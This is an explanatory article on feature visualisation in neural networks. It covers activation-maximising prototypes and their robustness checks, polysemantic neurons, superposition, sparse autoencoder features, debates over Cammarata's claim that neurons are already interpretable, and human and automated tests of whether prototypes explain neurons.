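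Researchers should shift the optimised image and the strongest photographs by a few pixels, or resize them by a few per cent, and measure the neuron's activation again. Activation may fall for both, because some neurons are sensitive to position. A much larger fall for the optimised image suggests that its activation depends on exact pixel patterns. If the optimiser already used random shifts, the test should include changes it didn't use, such as slight blurring.

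Testing the optimised image on a second network, as Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did, is a stronger check, but a neuron in one ordinary classifier has no exact counterpart in another.

Each neuron needs several runs from different starting points, with all the results reported. The neurons should be a random sample, because neurons chosen for their attractive prototypes may also have unusually high ratios.

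### A worked example with an invented neuron

In an invented example, a neuron has a dataset maximum of 8.0 over the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. A latent search produces a prototype with an activation of 11.2, which gives an activation ratio of 11.2/8.0 = 1.40. The best image made from text reaches 6.4, a ratio of 6.4/8.0 = 0.80.

A researcher then repeats the measurements under fairer conditions:

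| Condition | Prototype | Strongest photograph | Best text-made image | Prototype's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 11.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.40 |
| After saving and reloading each file | 10.8 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.35 |
| Average over 20 small shifts and resizings | 9.6 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 1.26 |

The prototype loses part of its advantage but still activates the neuron more strongly than the photograph does. If its average activation over the shifts and resizings had fallen to 3.1, the ratio would have been 0.41, and the original advantage would probably have been adversarial.

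The prototype was also the best of five runs, whose activations were 11.2, 10.3, 9.6, 9.0 and 7.4 when first measured. The lowest was below the photograph's activation. The researcher should therefore report that, before the other corrections, the median run (9.6) exceeds the dataset maximum by about 20% and the best run exceeds it by 40%.

The neuron's map shows that most of this excess comes from a larger area of the same pattern, and only a little from a stronger response at each place. In the photograph, the value is 20 over 40% of the map and zero elsewhere, so the average is 8.0. In the prototype, it is 21 over about 53% of the map, so the average is 11.2.

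The text-made image activated the neuron less than the strongest photograph did, but a ratio of 0.80 can still correspond to a very high activation. If the activations have an exponential tail, only about ten of the 1.28 million photographs would exceed 6.4. The description probably captures much of what the neuron responds to, even though the image's activation is far below the highest the neuron can reach.

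## Neurons that respond to several concepts

A prototype can activate a neuron more strongly than any image in the dataset and still be misleading, because it is only one image and many neurons respond strongly to several kinds. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the best-known example, a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated things, and monosemantic if a single feature determines whether it activates strongly. A milder case is a class neuron for grocery stores, which has to respond to both rows of produce and storefronts, even though they look quite different. These distinct kinds of image are the neuron's facets.

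### Why one prototype misleads

Suppose a neuron responds to two concepts, and c and d measure how clearly each one appears in an image, from 0 to 1:

a = ReLU(3c + 2d − 1)

The two concepts never occur together in the dataset. A clear image of c gives an activation of 3 − 1 = 2, and a clear image of d gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the dataset maximum is 2. While the neuron is active, increasing either concept raises the activation, so an optimiser increases both until c = d = 1 and the activation is 4. The activation ratio is 4/2 = 2, and the optimised image shows both concepts together, which no dataset image does.

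The image correctly shows that this neuron responds most to both concepts at once. But a neuron with the formula ReLU(4c + 4d − 4) would have the same prototype, with the same activation of 4, and wouldn't respond to either concept alone. The prototype therefore can't show whether the neuron detects each concept or only the combination.

Even whether both concepts appear depends on the limits of the search:

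| Limit on the search | c | d | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed overall size, c² + d² = 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 2.61 |
| Concepts compete for space, c + d = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the last limit, d disappears completely, and a researcher who saw only the prototype would probably call the neuron monosemantic.

The dataset images that most activate the neuron can hide the weaker concept in the same way. If 100 images clearly show c and 10,000 clearly show d, the top 100 all show c, although 99% of the images that activate the neuron show d.

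### Making one image for each facet

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried to recover the missing facets in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). They took images that a neuron should respond to, such as all the training photographs of its class, and grouped them by their activations in a late layer, where images with similar content lie close together. They then averaged the images near the centre of each group and started gradient ascent from each average. Each average is blurry but already has the colours and rough layout of one facet.

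Changing the starting point helps only if something keeps the search from merging the facets. With the formula above, ordinary gradient ascent ends at c = d = 1 from every start at which the neuron is active. Suppose the search also subtracts 5cd, to discourage a combination that never occurs in the data. The slopes for c and d are then 3 − 5d and 2 − 5c. From c = 0.2 and d = 0.8, the slopes are −1 and 1, so the search moves towards d alone. From c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, they are 2 and −2, so it moves towards c alone. If the search subtracted only cd, both slopes would always be positive and both starts would end in the same mixture. In a real network, local maxima can keep the facets apart without a penalty, but this isn't guaranteed.

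The researcher also chooses the number of groups. Ten groups lead to ten images even if the neuron has only one facet.

*Feature Visualization* uses a method that doesn't need any photographs. It optimises several images together and subtracts a diversity term, which is high when the images resemble one another. To compare images, the method calculates a Gram matrix for each, a table of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer activates at the same positions:

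G(i, j) = Σ over positions of (channel i × channel j)

The diversity term sums the cosine similarity between the matrices over all pairs of images. Each matrix is a sum over positions, so moving a dog from the left of an image to the right barely changes it, but replacing fur with metal changes it a lot.

The weight of this term can determine which images the search returns. Suppose we want two images for the neuron in the example and, for simplicity, compare their values of c and d directly. If both images show the mixture, their activations add up to 8 and their similarity is 1. If one shows c and the other shows d, their activations add up to 3 and their similarity is 0. With a weight of 4, the two mixtures score 4 and the separate concepts score 3, so the search returns two copies of the mixture. With a weight of 6, the scores are 2 and 3, so it returns one image of each concept.

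For one neuron, the diversity term produced animal faces in some images and car bodies in others. A single image would not have shown both. But *Feature Visualization* also warns that the term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways, so some of the variety may come from the method rather than the neuron.

VITAL matches an image's activations to those of real reference patches, which works poorly when the references show different concepts. Suppose a channel peaks at 10 in patches of animal faces and stays at 0 in patches of cars. If a neuron's 50 references contain 25 of each, the average peak is 5, which neither kind of patch produces. Görgün and colleagues therefore cluster the references and make a separate image from each cluster, so the target is 10 for the faces and 0 for the cars. This can only recover concepts that appear among the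 references, so it would miss the cars if the 50 strongest patches all showed faces.

### Measuring how polysemantic a neuron is

None of the three remedies shows whether a neuron really has several facets. Gupta and Kumar (2025) proposed a score for this in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They studied the last two stages of a ResNet-50, using images from Tiny-ImageNet, a small dataset with 200 classes. For each channel, they took the 50 patches with the highest activations, converted them into CLIP embeddings, and grouped them into two to five clusters, choosing the number that best separated the patches.

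Their index is a product of three scores:

PSI = S · Q · D

S measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, it takes the average distance p to the rest of the patch's own cluster and the average distance q to the nearest other cluster, then divides q − p by the larger of the two. For example, p = 0.2 and q = 0.5 give 0.6. Q measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images. D measures how clearly a text description fits each cluster, using the gap between the best and second-best matches among 1,602 prompts.

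Gupta and Kumar convert each score into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the level expected by chance, and multiply the three numbers to get the index. A channel therefore needs all three kinds of evidence to score well. A channel at chance on all three has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125, while one that is two standard deviations above chance on all three has an index of 0.88³, or about 0.68. Channel 1680 had a high index because its patches split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage. Channel 1721 scored lower because it responded consistently to dog faces.

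Most of the high-scoring channels in the last stage had two or three clusters. These counts are not reliable estimates of how many concepts a neuron responds to, because the search tried only two to five clusters and could not have returned one.

The index is also sensitive to its settings. Gupta and Kumar recalculated it with fewer patches and compared the resulting neuron rankings with the one from 50 patches. The rank correlation was about 0.21 with 10 patches and only 0.42 with 40, even though those 40 patches are all among the 50. When they changed the text encoder, the D scores of 200 neurons had a rank correlation of about 0.21 with the originals. Part of the instability could be noise, since they estimated chance levels from only 20 random samples. The prompts may also contribute, because each of the 267 names and concepts appears in six phrasings, so the two best matches for a cluster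 could be phrasings of the same concept.

A more basic problem with S is how Gupta and Kumar estimate its chance level. They apply random rotations to the embeddings, but a rotation leaves every distance between patches unchanged, and S depends only on those distances. The rotated patches therefore have the same cluster structure as the originals, and any difference in score must come from something else, such as the random starting points of the clustering. Yet S perfectly separated real neurons from the chance baseline in the last stage, which is hard to explain if the procedure works as described.

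Gupta and Kumar found that the median index in the last stage was above the 75th percentile of the stage before it. They conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth. The increase could also be because neurons in the last stage respond more to objects and less to textures, and class labels and text prompts describe objects better than textures. Q and D could then rise even if the number of concepts per neuron stayed the same.

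They also tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the most activating patch of an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the neuron's typical range. Patches from an unrelated neuron or from the neuron's other cluster lowered it, so the two clusters aren't interchangeable. This is a little odd, because patches in both clusters were chosen for their high activations. The rest of the image, which still showed the original scene, may have affected the response.

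### Superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that people often confuse the two. The idea behind superposition is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each concept had its own neuron. Representing the same number of concepts takes far fewer neurons if each concept corresponds to a combination of activations.

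For example, two neurons A and B can represent three concepts:

| Concept | A | B | How a later neuron can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | ReLU(A − B) |
| Snow | 0 | 1 | ReLU(B − A) |
| Car | 1 | 1 | ReLU(A + B − 1) |

Each formula in the last column gives 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other two. Neuron A responds to cats and cars, which would seem arbitrary if we looked only at A. The formulas fail when a photograph shows a cat in the snow. Both neurons are then at 1, so the later neurons detect a car and miss the cat and the snow. The arrangement works only if cats and snow rarely appear together. In general, superposition is most useful for rare concepts, because two rare concepts appear together even less often than either appears alone.

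A neuron can also be polysemantic even when there are enough neurons to give each concept its own. For example, two neurons could represent the concepts c and d as c + d and c − d, so that both neurons respond to both concepts.

### How sparse autoencoders change the target

If a concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, researchers should visualise the combination. Sparse autoencoders look for such combinations automatically. If h is the list of activations in a layer, an SAE calculates its features and rebuilds h as follows:

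fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ), and h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each feature has a list of weights wᵢ that detects it and a direction dᵢ that it adds to the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activating many features at once. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

To make a prototype for an SAE feature, a researcher uses the same search but maximises fᵢ instead of one neuron's activation. In the example with cats, snow and cars, an optimiser that maximises neuron A would draw a cat and a car together, because each adds 1 to the activation. The feature for cats is ReLU(A − B). A car raises A and B equally, so adding one to the image doesn't increase the feature's activation, and the resulting picture is cleaner than the neuron's.

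The feature for cars, ReLU(A + B − 1), doesn't have this protection. A car alone gives 1, but a car with a cat in the snow gives 3. An SAE feature can therefore still have a prototype that mixes concepts, even if it responds to only one concept in the dataset.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1, where previous work had found neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. The SAEs found curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covered, and split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. However, an SAE is a second network, and if it merges two concepts or splits one badly, the prototype will show that mistake.

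### Channels and features in Stable Diffusion

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* compares the two kinds of target directly. It studies one attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the diffusion model is itself the network under study. The search changes the compressed image that the model works on, and a decoder then turns the result into a picture. Because a unit can play different roles at different stages of denoising, the researchers picked up to three time steps at which it was most often among the 20 most active, and made separate images for each step.

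Each search started from an image that the model generated with the unit artificially strengthened, a technique called steering. This was necessary because searches that started from random noise ended in noise, for both channels and SAE features.

| Target | Usual activation | Highest optimised activation | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | 3 to 5 | 14.3 | Mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur |
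| Channel 1214 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 11.7 | Butterfly shapes at one time step, noise at two others |
| SAE feature 9984 | At most 3 to 4 | 10.6 | Diagonal strokes at every time step |

The searches clearly raised the channels' activations, but most of the resulting images were hard to interpret. The paper describes these images as adversarial maxima of polysemantic directions. High activation can't fully explain the difficulty, because feature 9984's images were consistent even though it reached about 2.7 times the top of its usual range. The channels reached about 2.9 and 3.3 times the top of theirs.

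Feature 9984 is also the best example here of why optimising images is useful. The dataset images that activated it shared a diagonal composition, from top left to bottom right, but no object or texture. A person who looked only at these photographs could easily miss the pattern. The images for another feature, 10331, showed a human figure at two time steps and nothing recognisable at a third. Its highest activation, 6.7, came at the least active of the three steps, so a search limited to the most active step would have missed its strongest image.

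The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers judged the images by eye and presented only two channels and a handful of features in detail, so the examples may not be typical. They also used different settings for each type of target. They penalised differences between neighbouring values and smoothed the gradient for the channels but not for the SAE features, which started from images made with ten times stronger steering. It was reasonable to choose the settings that gave the best images for each type, but the SAE may therefore not account for the entire difference.

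I would be cautious about treating an unreadable image as proof of polysemanticity, and two of the paper's own examples show why.

In the dataset, channel 25 responded only to animals, so its mixture of eyes, paws and fur may reflect one broad theme. The search for SAE feature 14 first produced a muddy texture. With stronger random transformations and a penalty that kept the latent values in their normal distribution, the search for the same feature produced a clear image of cables, which matched the feature's dataset examples.

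### The cat-and-car neuron reread

SAEs are worth the effort only if neurons are hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons are not hard to interpret. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI start-up, and was one of the researchers who made the cat-and-car neuron (4e:55 in InceptionV1) famous in 2020. The usual view, as described on AISafety.info, was that cats and cars share no underlying feature and that the neuron came to respond to both by chance.

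thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the passage in which Cammarata describes changing his mind. He had seen the neuron's image grid hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing it might show, and his answer was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car can form a similar outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

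The flames and pool tables are the most persuasive part of this evidence, because they are neither cats nor cars. A neuron that had simply acquired two unrelated concepts would have no reason to respond to them. But the V shape may not explain the whole response. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Suppose v measures the V shape, and c and d measure cats and cars:

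a = ReLU(3v + c + d − 1)

A V-shaped flame gives an activation of 2, a V-shaped cat gives 3, and a round-faced cat gives 0. This neuron activates only for V shapes, and it responds more to V-shaped cats and cars than to other V-shaped things. To find out whether 4e:55 works like this, we would have to compare its activations on V shapes with and without a cat or a car.

If Cammarata is right, the remedies for polysemanticity can mislead researchers. Clustering by content would separate the cats from the cars and produce two clear prototypes, neither of which would reveal the V. The polysemanticity index could also give such a neuron a high score, since cats and cars form separate clusters with different labels and names. A single prototype that blends the two might be more informative here, because it would keep what they share. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons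 that detect a pose or outline shared by different objects.

#### The original evidence for superposition

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to many researchers. In InceptionV1, a car feature connects to several neurons in the next layer that seem to detect dogs. He and Chris Olah originally thought the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, as the formula ReLU(A + B − 1) does in the example with neurons A and B. Cammarata now says that no later neuron in InceptionV1 recovers the car feature from the dog neurons, and that the connections are ordinary generalisation. He knows of no other published circuit like it.

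Cammarata instead attributes the confusing neurons in the late layers to the network's architecture, which he says made them learn badly. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he puts the figure at 99% to 100% in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity, these networks should have mixed unrelated concepts most.

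This is a good test of the idea that a lack of space forces networks to mix concepts, although "easily interpretable" is Cammarata's own judgement. It doesn't make the original network's neurons any easier to interpret, and researchers studying an existing classifier usually can't retrain it.

*Curve Detectors* examined dataset images that activated InceptionV1's curve neurons to different degrees and concluded that these neurons are not polysemantic, since any secondary function would have to be rare. But the SAE study of the network's early layers found curve detectors that did not appear among the individual neurons. A network can therefore have some neurons that are easy to interpret while other features are spread across several neurons.

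### The audits of language models

In the essay, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and a pole is apparently one of these two directions.

A neuron with one main function can still respond to several things. Cammarata explains this as recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would reasonably call the neuron polysemantic.

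The percentages depend on how far down the activation range the audit goes. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these count as one concept is a matter of judgement. Cammarata acknowledges this and considers the figure a rough guide. Among strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but his samples are small. A prototype is similarly limited because it shows only what activates the neuron most strongly.

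Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error on that estimate is only about four percentage points either way, but the two figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that the 2023 study counted the neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half of the variance in activation, and found 5,203. An explanation can correctly name a neuron's main meaning and still fail that test. In Oikarinen and colleagues' study of vision models, even the best method's descriptions explained less than 4% of the variance on average. thezvi also warns against directly comparing 1.7% with 90%, figures that come from different models.

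*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published before the essay, provides some independent support for studying neurons directly. It found that neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used this to trace circuits through the neurons themselves. This removes one reason for preferring SAEs, but a neuron that rarely fires can still fire for several unrelated reasons.

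### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its example neurons look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Nanda and Cammarata could agree on every image and sentence that activates a neuron and still disagree on whether "do it yourself" and "iy" share a meaning.

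Nanda's other objection applies whatever the definition. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that we may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that we understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could do something different in combination with another neuron. In the table with neurons A and B, for example, A means "cat" when B is off and "car" when B is on, which no prototype of A alone could reveal.

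Other critics doubt that the essay explains much of a model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90% probably describe different kinds of understanding, since naming what activates a neuron is much easier than explaining how millions of neurons together produce an answer.

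Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and promises a technical companion paper, which will cover larger models such as Kimi K3 in more detail. It would be useful for that paper to measure how often people find a common theme where none exists. thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded, and so did the Bengali when translated. This is impressive detective work, but someone who looks hard enough may find a link between almost any set of examples. The annotators in the BERT study, for example, found patterns in most lists from arbitrary directions. A fair control would mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons, present them as one neuron's, and count how often an investigator still finds a single meaning.

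## Testing whether a prototype explains the neuron

If people understand what a neuron detects, they should be able to predict how it will respond to new images. A prototype can activate the neuron strongly without giving them this understanding. Someone who studies an image with an activation ratio of 1.4, for example, may still have no idea which photographs the neuron responds to. Researchers therefore test prototypes by having people make predictions that can be scored as right or wrong.

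### Choosing between two photographs

In the usual version of the test, a participant sees nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and picks the one they think activates it more. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time. If the strong examples show curved stripes and the weak ones show smooth surfaces, the participant should pick a zebra over an egg.

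Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this test on channels from many layers of InceptionV1. The examples were either images optimised with the Fourier method or strongly and weakly activating ImageNet photographs. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. These are the percentages of correct answers:

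| Experiment | Examples shown | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 82 | 92 |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 72 | 91 |
| Second | One strong | 64 | 73 |

Participants who saw no examples scored close to chance, so the optimised images helped. But the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople. Using neurons hand-picked for their clear visualisations raised accuracy only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance.

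The comparison may favour photographs because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually explain a neuron to understand how it responds to natural images. This is reasonable if prediction is the only goal. But if all the strong examples show birds on branches, a participant can correctly choose a bird on a branch over a car without knowing whether the neuron detects the bird or the branch.

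*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) introduced the covered-photograph task that the developers of MACO and VITAL later adapted. The task addresses this problem because someone who knows that the neuron detects birds should choose the copy of the photograph where the bird is still visible. In the original study, optimised images helped participants, but no more than strongly activating photographs did. This is disappointing because the task tests whether people can separate causes from things that merely accompany them, and optimised images are supposed to be especially good at showing that difference.

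### Larger networks and harder choices

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues gave the two-photograph test to online workers for nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each network and each type of example, they recruited workers until 63 had passed attention checks. Each of the 63 completed 40 trials, which gave 30 answers for each of 84 randomly chosen neurons.

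With photographs as examples, people predicted the neurons' responses correctly about 80% of the time, whichever network the neurons came from. They did no better on any newer network than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on the most recent designs. Neurons in larger networks were no easier to predict, even though a larger network has more room to give each concept its own neuron.

The results for optimised images show that an activation ratio is a poor measure of how well an image explains a neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the optimisation for each neuron until the images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. These images still helped people less than photographs did in every network where they were tested. The researchers left out vision transformers because they had no reliable way to make optimised images for them.

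Noise in the optimised images is probably part of the reason. Optimised images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial patterns were much more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still considerably more helpful.

The researchers then gave people a harder choice, using two versions of ResNet-50. They replaced the strongest photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of activation, and made the weakly activating photographs less extreme too. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised images. The stronger photograph in each pair still activated the neuron unusually strongly, so people had apparently learned to recognise little beyond a neuron's most extreme images.

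This harder test would be unfair if the strongest images formed a separate group with a different meaning from those just below. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that they don't, because the number of images falls smoothly as activation rises, with no second peak. But a smooth distribution can still contain several concepts. For example, the response of the ResNet-50 neuron for skiing and dog-like animals would be hard to predict from its strongest images, however clear they were.

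### Right answers without understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can partly solve the two-photograph test by elimination. If the weak examples show corn, a participant can reject a picture of corn and choose the other photograph without knowing what the neuron detects. The researchers replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

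In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines reverses the order, because ViT-B/32's score is more than 26 points above its baseline, while ResNet-50's is 23 points above.

Elimination may also affect the comparison between optimised images and photographs, since one set of weak examples could be easier to use than the other. The single-example results in the table avoid this problem because participants saw no weak examples. Photographs still led by nine points in those results.

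Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests with no wrong option to eliminate. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. To score a click, the researchers find its percentile p on a map of the feature's activity across the photograph. They set the percentile of the average activity, m, to a score of 0.5. A click above the average scores:

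s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m)

If the average lies at the 70th percentile and the click at the 85th, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. Without this adjustment, a feature that covers most of a photograph and one that covers a small spot would have different chance levels.

They applied the tests to SAE features from six vision transformers, using 13,400 answers from 377 people. The median click score, out of 100, ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for ViT-B, an ordinary classifier. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the study can't separate the MACO image's contribution from the rest. Repeating the study with one type of example at a time would show how much each contributes.

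*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a task closer to predicting the activation itself. Participants named a feature from five strongly activating photographs, then estimated whether its activation on other images was low, medium or high. They took an average of 25 minutes to do this for two SAE features, one for leafless branches and one for water, which shows why researchers want to automate such tests.

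### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Even the simpler two-photograph test would cost about $25,000 for all the neurons in GoogLeNet. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph q, the computer takes its average similarity to the strong examples and subtracts its average similarity to the weak ones. If the result is Δ(q), the estimated probability of a correct choice is:

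p = σ(α · (Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)))

Here q₊ is the strongly activating photograph and q₋ is the weakly activating one. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a scale fitted to people's answers. Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q₋ has 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ(q₊) = 0.3 and Δ(q₋) = −0.1, a difference of 0.4. If α were 5, p would be σ(2), or about 0.88. A neuron's score is the average over 20 such choices.

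Across neurons, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy. The researchers estimated that noise in the human answers limited this correlation to 0.82. The scores also correctly predicted which untested neurons 236 new participants would find easiest and hardest. The researchers then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest average, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower.

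However, the method probably shares the weaknesses of the test it imitates. It compares photographs with the weak examples too, so it can succeed by elimination. A high score also doesn't require the neuron to have learned anything. A ResNet-50 with random weights scored above chance, and its neurons seemed to respond mostly to colour.

The main results use dataset photographs as examples. If researchers used generated prototypes instead, the score would mainly measure whether a prototype looks like the photographs that activate the neuron. A prototype that resembles none of them would score poorly, but one that copied their shared background could still score well.

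*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automatically measures how clearly the examples share a theme and whether they show several distinct things, and compares these measures with people's opinions. A clear theme makes an explanation easier to state, but the theme still has to predict the neuron's responses.

### Do prototypes and photographs take similar paths?

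A prototype could also activate a neuron through a different path in the network than photographs do. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) checked this for class neurons in InceptionV1, using images made with the Fourier method. If a prototype for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should also activate earlier-layer neurons that respond to features such as paws.

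For each layer, the researchers calculated the rank correlation r between the activations of two images. They did this for a prototype and a photograph of the same class, for two photographs of the same class, and for two photographs of different classes. They then put the results on a common scale:

similarity = (r_prototype − r_different)/(r_same − r_different)

A similarity of 1 means that the prototype resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than an unrelated photograph does. If the prototype's correlation with photographs of its class were 0.42, the correlation among those photographs 0.50, and their correlation with unrelated photographs 0.40, the similarity would be (0.42 − 0.40)/(0.50 − 0.40) = 0.2.

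The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most of the network, a cat prototype therefore resembled a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of a pizza would. Differences in the earliest layers may not matter, since a useful prototype could have unusual colours or edges. It is more worrying that they continue into layers supposed to detect parts of objects.

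The scale may somewhat understate a prototype's resemblance to its class, because its upper and lower limits both come from pairs of photographs. A prototype can lose similarity just by not looking like a photograph. Comparing the cat prototype with photographs of pizzas as well as cats would separate this effect from a lack of resemblance to cats.

Geirhos and colleagues present the check as a necessary condition, so passing it doesn't prove that a prototype is reliable. Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes for ResNet-18 were closer to the class average than real photographs were, and would score about 1.4 on a scale like this one.

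Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing how it responds to photographs. They therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on the visualisations.

### What the strongest image leaves undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues asked a more basic question: even if a perfect search found the images that activate a neuron most and least, how well could those images and their activations predict the neuron's activation for any other image?

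Let c and d again measure how clearly two features appear in an image, and suppose that the neuron follows one of these formulas:

a = 0.9c + 0.1d, or a = 0.1c + 0.9d

Both neurons have the same prototype, c = d = 1, with an activation of 1, and both have their lowest activation, 0, when neither feature is present. But an image that shows only c activates the first neuron at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. Someone who knows only the two extreme images can't tell which neuron they are studying. Their safest guess for the activation on the c-only image is 0.5, halfway between the lowest and highest activations, and they could make that guess without looking at the prototype.

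If we guess that an image's activation is at the midpoint of the neuron's range, we are never wrong by more than half that range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether another image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold even if we know that the neuron's activation only rises as its inputs increase. Better guarantees are possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

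The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that another neuron with the same extreme images could always make a prediction fail, but not that trained networks contain many such neurons. People in the prediction tests did much better than chance, probably because similar-looking images often activate a neuron to a similar degree. The same limit applies to strongly activating photographs, so the theorem is no reason to prefer them to prototypes. More measurements would help in either case. In the example, one image showing only c would distinguish the two neurons.

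### Changing one thing in a real photograph

A neuron counterfactual is a photograph that researchers have changed as little as possible to raise or lower one neuron's activation. For example, DiG-IN removed the sand from the fiddler crab photograph. The edit suggests that the neuron's response to this real photograph depended on the sand, while a prototype full of sand would show only that sand can activate the neuron.

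Feature accentuation is a related technique that starts gradient ascent from a photograph instead of random noise. It raises the activation while limiting how far the image x can move from the original photograph x₀:

maximise a(x) − λ · D(x, x₀)

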